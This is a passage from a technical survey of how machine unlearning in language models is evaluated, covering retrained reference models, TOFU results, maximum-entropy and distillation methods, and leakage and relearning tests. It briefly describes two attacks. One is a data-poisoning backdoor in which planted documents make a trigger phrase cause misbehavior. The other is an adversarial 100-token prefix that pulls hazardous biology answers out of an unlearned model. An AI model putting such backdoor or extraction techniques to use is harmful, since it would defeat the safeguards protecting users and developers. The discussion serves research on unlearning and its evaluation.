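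Maini and colleagues considered the competition's design for TOFU but rejected it because training hundreds of language models would take too much compute. Triantafillou and colleagues themselves raise a related objection. If checking an unlearned model takes more compute than retraining, a developer might as well retrain. The check is worth running only if a method that passes once can be trusted on new forget sets.

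### The distance between two references

A smaller experiment can measure the most important quantity, the distance between two independently trained references. Without it, the distance between an unlearned model and a reference has no clear meaning. The developer trains at least two reference models with different seeds and compares them using the same measure and questions as for the unlearned model. An unlearned model passes on that measure if it is no further from the references than they are from each other.

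Cho and colleagues also used this control for image generators. They removed Van Gogh's style from the training data and trained two references, which were 1.9 apart on FADE. The full model was 108 from its reference, and all four unlearning methods they tested moved it further away, to between 149 and 328. These figures are approximate because image generators don't provide exact probabilities, but the gap is far too large for the seed to explain.

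Maini and colleagues ran a looser version of the control by comparing reference models trained on 90, 95 and 99 percent of the authors. For authors that neither model in a pair had trained on, the p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. This is reassuring about the truth ratio, but a proper control would keep the retain set fixed and change only the seed.

The relative membership score shows why the control matters, because it sets one reference at zero and the usual 5 percent band around it is narrow. If that reference has an AUC of 0.47, the band runs from about 0.447 to 0.494, so a second reference with an AUC of 0.50, equivalent to guessing, would score +6.4 and fail. *GROM* (2026), a recent paper on a fast unlearning method, reports a score of −3.8 on MUSE's news articles. That is much better than the scores above 100 it reports for some older methods, but whether it is better than −7 depends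 on how much retrained models vary.

Two references give only one distance, which may be unusually small or large. Three give three distances, but a developer needs more to estimate how often a correct model would fail the test. The developer should also run the unlearning method several times, because its results vary too. All the references must follow the same recipe as the model under test. A difference in recipe may explain why the exact replay in *Unlearning at Scale* didn't match TOFU's published reference. A second reference trained with the replay's own recipe would have helped to test that explanation.

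## Should an unlearned model copy its answers?

The tests in the previous section all penalize a model for differing from a never-trained model. This makes sense only if developers should want the never-trained model's answers, which some researchers doubt. They object that those answers may be false or may still disclose the fact meant to be forgotten, that some unlearning methods leak less than a never-trained model does, and that a model can copy the answers while keeping the knowledge.

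### Invented answers

In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) examined what TOFU's never-trained model outputs about the forgotten authors. One such author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, has a father who is a civil engineer and a mother who is unemployed. In the model's answer, her father is a "renowned makeup artist" and her mother is a research scientist. GPT-4o classified 74 percent of the model's answers to the forgotten questions as hallucinations, or confabulations.

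Yuan and colleagues think such answers could expose a developer to legal claims. If someone asks for deletion and then finds the model inventing a career for her father, she can't tell whether the unlearning caused the error or the model makes such errors anyway. Other people may believe the invention and repeat it. To correct them, she might have to publish the facts she wanted removed.

They also argue that the never-trained model's answers are too unpredictable to use as a target, because a language model can word an answer in countless ways, whereas an image classifier picks from a few labels. They cite the cost of retraining and the difficulty of finding all the relevant text as further problems.

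Their alternative target is a model with random weights, which has no information about anybody. They assume that such a model gives every possible next token the same probability. For each token of a forgotten question and its answer, their method minimizes

loss = KL(P ‖ U) = log K − H(P).

P is the model's probabilities for the next token, and U gives each of the K tokens in the vocabulary probability 1/K. H(P) = −Σ p log p is the entropy of P, which is highest when all the probabilities are equal. The loss can't fall below zero, so it avoids the collapse that gradient ascent can cause. The method also trains the model as usual on text to be kept.

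A never-trained model would do badly by this measure. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and a never-trained model answers "Szeged" 70 percent of the time, "Budapest" 20 percent and "I don't know" 10 percent, each starting with a different token. Its loss on the first token is 10.4 − 0.8 = 9.6. A model certain of "Budapest" has a loss of 10.4, so both are almost equally far from the target. A model that reached the target would pick tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, including punctuation and fragments of words.

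Yuan and colleagues tested the method on TOFU and on 20 real people about whom Llama 3 8B could already answer questions well. They scored forgetting as 1 minus the average of five measures, such as word overlap with the correct answer. They measured usefulness with questions about other real people. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table gives the results for the 20 real people, and its last column averages five tests of general ability.

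| Method | Forgetting | Usefulness on other people | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| "I don't know" training with answer preservation | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

All the methods except the last also trained the model on the original answers about other people. Maximum entropy caused the most forgetting and the least damage to general ability. It also caused more forgetting on TOFU than the other methods of its kind, while keeping the model useful.

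The last two rows cover a different remedy, teaching the model to abstain. Plain "I don't know" training made the model refuse questions about other people as well. Yuan and colleagues added answer preservation, which penalizes the model if a refusal becomes more likely than the original answer on a question it should still answer. This kept the model useful for questions about other people, but its score on the trivia test TriviaQA still fell from 51 to 34 percent.

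None of these scores uses a never-trained model for comparison. TOFU has such a model, and its answers had an average word overlap of 0.41 with the correct ones. That overlap would lower its forgetting score, even though it was never trained on the facts to be forgotten.

A later variant may bring back the invented answers. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) evens out the probabilities of only the most likely next tokens, because the unlikely ones take up most of the computation and hardly affect the output. But if the most likely continuations of "Ilona Derzsi was born in" are all towns, evening out their probabilities may make the model name a random town.

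Yoon and colleagues reply to the objection about false answers that the relevant question is whether a retrained model would invent them too.

A defender of the standard can add that the 74 percent comes from one pipeline, and that a pipeline that teaches abstention may give a different result. "Unpredictable" is also too strong, because the three references that Cho and colleagues trained with different seeds assigned high probability to many of the same invented answers.

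Yuan and colleagues describe a real harm, but it isn't specific to unlearning. A model that invents careers for Derzsi's parents will probably do the same for other people it has no facts about, so the developer has a reason to teach it to decline to answer questions about all of them. If it declined only for people who had requested deletion, its refusals would reveal who they were.

### Answers that still disclose the fact

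A never-trained model can also answer correctly when the person would prefer it didn't, as when it answers "Budapest" from the festival programme. Yoon and colleagues accept this but argue that, like invented answers, it doesn't count against the definition. In their view, a developer who wants the model to abstain even when legitimately used text contains the answer is deciding how the product should behave, and that needs a different name and test.

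One of their examples is a request to make a model forget how to build bombs. Someone has to decide whether the model should withhold only step-by-step instructions or also the general chemistry behind them. Retraining can't determine this, because the choice depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

They sort the other aims and methods that papers call "unlearning" into five overlapping groups. The table's last column draws mostly on their comparison of each group with retraining.

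| Proposed name | What the developer does | How a never-trained model may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Lowers the probability of chosen answers | It may still give them, from retained text |
| Obfuscation | Makes the model's predictions vague or its internal activations uninformative | It may answer confidently |
| Knowledge editing | Trains in a replacement answer | It may never give that replacement |
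| Behavioural refusal | Trains the model to decline | It may answer, rightly or wrongly |
| Inference-time intervention | Filters or alters inputs and outputs, leaving the weights alone | Its weights never held the deleted text's influence |

Gradient ascent and NPO are in the suppression group, and the maximum-entropy method is in the obfuscation group. Yoon and colleagues agree that keeping a model from disclosing something is often all a developer needs. But they complain that researchers justify a method by the need to delete data and then report only that the model has stopped giving certain answers.

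Yoon and colleagues would let researchers check a deletion without retraining a leading model. They suggest substitutes, such as repeating only the training stage that used the forget set, running the comparison on a smaller model, or using the last copy of the model saved before it trained on that data. Researchers should state what the substitute fails to capture. If no reasonable substitute exists, they should claim only what they tested, such as non-disclosure.

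They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", as long as each qualifier had its own standard of evidence.

Data poisoning shows why the strict aim should be kept separate. Suppose an attacker plants documents in the training data so that a certain phrase makes the model misbehave. A developer who finds the documents can stop the model from repeating them, but the phrase may still trigger the misbehavior. A model that never trained on the documents would not have learned that response. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such effects.

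The argument is convincing as a matter of definition, but it doesn't settle which aim to choose in practice. Yoon and colleagues say they aren't judging which is preferable, so the developer still has to find out which one Derzsi cares about. If she cares about both, the developer could first compare the model with a never-trained one while all output filters are off, then switch the filters on and test whether anyone can still get the fact out.

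### Scores below the reference

Some methods leak less than retraining would. In the TOFU experiment by Kim and colleagues, the never-trained model leaked on 23.75 percent of the 400 direct questions. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, leaked on none. CURE, the paper's own method of checking and rewriting answers, leaked on 2.25 percent.

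Whether this is a success depends on the goal. Kim and colleagues define theirs as follows. For every question x and every fact k to be hidden,

Pr[the answer reveals k | x] ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance, and the model's general ability must stay about the same. By this rule a lower leakage rate is always better, and retraining has no special status. If ε is 5 percent, the never-trained model fails. CURE's averages are within the limit, although an average can't show that every single question is.

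The definition of unlearning makes the never-trained model's own rate the target. Gradient difference misses that rate by 23.75 points, and CURE falls 21.5 points below it. On indirect questions, however, CURE is above the reference, at 4.80 percent compared with 3.60 percent.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their goal differs from the usual one of matching a never-trained model. Because such a model can still output the details meant to be forgotten, they conclude that matching it isn't quite enough and that minimizing leakage is more practical for real uses.

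They also measured how likely the never-trained model would be to produce another model's answer, which they call plausibility. It is a typical probability per token over the answer's first 15 tokens.

| Model | Leakage, direct questions | Plausibility of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 98.25% | 0.123 |
| Never-trained model | 23.75% | 0.858 |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 0.006 |
| DPO | 1.50% | 0.013 |
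| CURE | 2.25% | 0.144 |

Kim and colleagues consider CURE's plausibility a good result because it is about the same as the full model's, which suggests that the rewriting has not spoiled the answers. By the never-trained standard the result is poor, because CURE's answers are hardly more typical of a never-trained model than the full model's are. Gradient difference produces answers much further from a never-trained model's. Its leakage rate is perfect, but it seriously damages the model, reducing the word-overlap score on questions about the retained authors to 0.54, compared with nearly 1 for the full model.

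Meeting Kim and colleagues' goal doesn't satisfy Yuan and colleagues either. In one published example, CURE changes the occupation of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father from civil engineer to "renowned artist". The new answer discloses nothing true about him, but it is the kind of invented answer that worried Yuan and colleagues.

Going below the reference can also signal a fault. A system that keeps naming specific answers but is right less often than a guesser would be is probably broken or using the correct answer to avoid it. CURE openly uses the correct answer, which it looks up in a database of facts to hide. Anyone who can run the model without this added step gets the original answers.

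A model can also reveal the truth by avoiding it. Suppose that a never-trained model, asked for Derzsi's country, says "Hungary" 70 percent of the time, "Romania" 20 percent and "Slovakia" 10 percent. A filter that replaced every "Hungary" with one of the others would score zero for leakage. But someone who asked 20 times and never got the most obvious answer would have good reason to suspect a filter, and could then infer that the answer is Hungary. Without a filter, the model would avoid "Hungary" 20 times in a row only about three times in a hundred billion. Abstaining avoids this problem if the model also abstains about similar people who never made a request.

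### Same answers, different weights

Copying the never-trained model's answers may also remove too little knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to match a never-trained model's outputs almost perfectly, then tested whether the knowledge was gone.

They trained small models from scratch for each of two tasks. The unlearning target was a whole skill rather than a set of documents about one person.

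| | Language task | Arithmetic task |
|---|---|---|
| Skill to forget | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Skill to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Model size | About 100 million weights | About 300 million weights |
| Training data, full model | About 2 billion tokens, half of them Korean | About 100 million tokens, with all four operations and English text |
| Training data, never-trained model | About 1 billion tokens of English | About 100 million tokens, with addition, subtraction and English text |
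| Data for relearning | About 8 million tokens | About 2 million tokens |

The full model then became the "student" in a procedure called distillation, which adjusted its probabilities at each token towards the never-trained model's. The training text included the material to be forgotten. A second student started from random weights and went through the same training. For both students, the remaining difference from the never-trained model's outputs approached zero.

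Lee and colleagues then trained both students and the never-trained model on the forgotten material for 500 steps, at ten different learning rates, and compared how quickly each model learned the skill. The student that had started as the full model learned significantly faster than the never-trained model in both tasks, at every learning rate. The student that had started from random weights learned about as fast as the never-trained model.

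Both students had the same teacher and the same lessons, so the difference must come from their starting weights. Training the full model to match outputs had made it behave as if it knew no Korean, but much of what it had learned about Korean was still in its weights.

Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary unlearning methods, including one that maximizes entropy, as Yuan and colleagues propose. In the arithmetic task, this method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 to about 1 percent, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88 to 80 percent. A little training quickly restored the lost skill. When Lee and colleagues distilled the unlearned model into one with random starting weights, the new model relearned the skill much more slowly.

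Distilling into a completely new model takes a lot of computation, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise.

The model is unchanged when α = 0 and starts again from random weights when α and β are both 1. At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as retraining did, with 60 to 80 percent as much computation. On a larger model with about 2 billion weights, it also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by an average of 4.88 percent, and it did no better overall than some other methods. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little distillation in that case.

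The result is a problem for output comparisons, but not for exact unlearning, the strict definition, which compares distributions over weights. The student that started as the full model would fail that comparison. Yoon and colleagues already recommend a further check: training the unlearned model and a retrained one a little more to see whether the forgotten material returns in only one of them.

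It is less clear how far the result applies to a single fact. Korean made up half of the full model's training data and must have shaped a large part of its weights. One biography of Derzsi would affect them far less. The models were also tiny by current standards.

### Tests that teach the answer

Relearning tests can mislead in the other direction, because the extra training may itself teach the model the knowledge the test is meant to detect. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that this happens.

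Researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the untrained questions rose significantly, although it had no earlier knowledge of the authors to recover. An auditor who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that the unlearning had failed.

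Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to patterns shared by TOFU's fictitious authors. Practice with the multiple-choice format could also have contributed. There are ten questions about each author, so some training and test questions may have been about the same person unless the split kept each author's questions together.

Prompts can carry information too. In an earlier study that Feng and colleagues discuss, attackers searched for a 100-token prefix that would make an unlearned model answer questions on hazardous biology. With the prefix, the model correctly answered nearly 55 percent of about 1,300 questions with four options each. Storing the answers to 55 percent of the questions takes about 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a 32,000-token vocabulary can hold about 1,500. The prefix therefore had room for the answers, though this calculation doesn't show that it contained them.

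The answer format also matters. With a prefix of this kind, a model scored 53.9 percent when it chose a letter, but 26.3 percent when it wrote out the answer. Guessing among four letters would score 25 percent. Much of the apparent recovery may therefore have been skill at picking letters.

Feng and colleagues recommend tests that put as little new information into the model as possible. A never-trained model also helps, because researchers can run the same test on it. Suppose an unlearned model and a never-trained one both answer "Budapest" 20 percent of the time. After a little training on other facts about Derzsi, the unlearned model gives that answer 60 percent of the time and the never-trained model 50 percent. Most of the rise then comes from the training in the test, and only the 10-point difference suggests a leftover trace.

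Lee and colleagues controlled for this by giving all three models the same relearning data, so the warning doesn't undermine their main finding. It is a bigger problem for studies that report only how much an unlearned model recovered.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about aims

Experiments can settle several of these disagreements. Researchers can measure how often a particular pipeline produces a never-trained model that invents answers, whether retained documents let that model answer correctly, and whether an unlearned model relearns the removed material faster than the never-trained model learns it. There is still little evidence on relearning speed for large models and single facts.

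No experiment can show whether 2.25 percent leakage is better than 23.75 percent. Kim and colleagues want to prevent disclosure, while Yoon and colleagues define unlearning as removing influence, so they could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which result is better. Experiments also can't show whether a false answer about Derzsi is worse than a refusal, or whether a model should withhold a correct guess.

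What an aim requires can depend on whether the developer publishes the weights. If Derzsi cares only about disclosure and the developer keeps the weights private, a reliable output filter may be enough for her. If the developer publishes them, anyone can remove the filter or train the model further, so what remains in the weights also matters to her.
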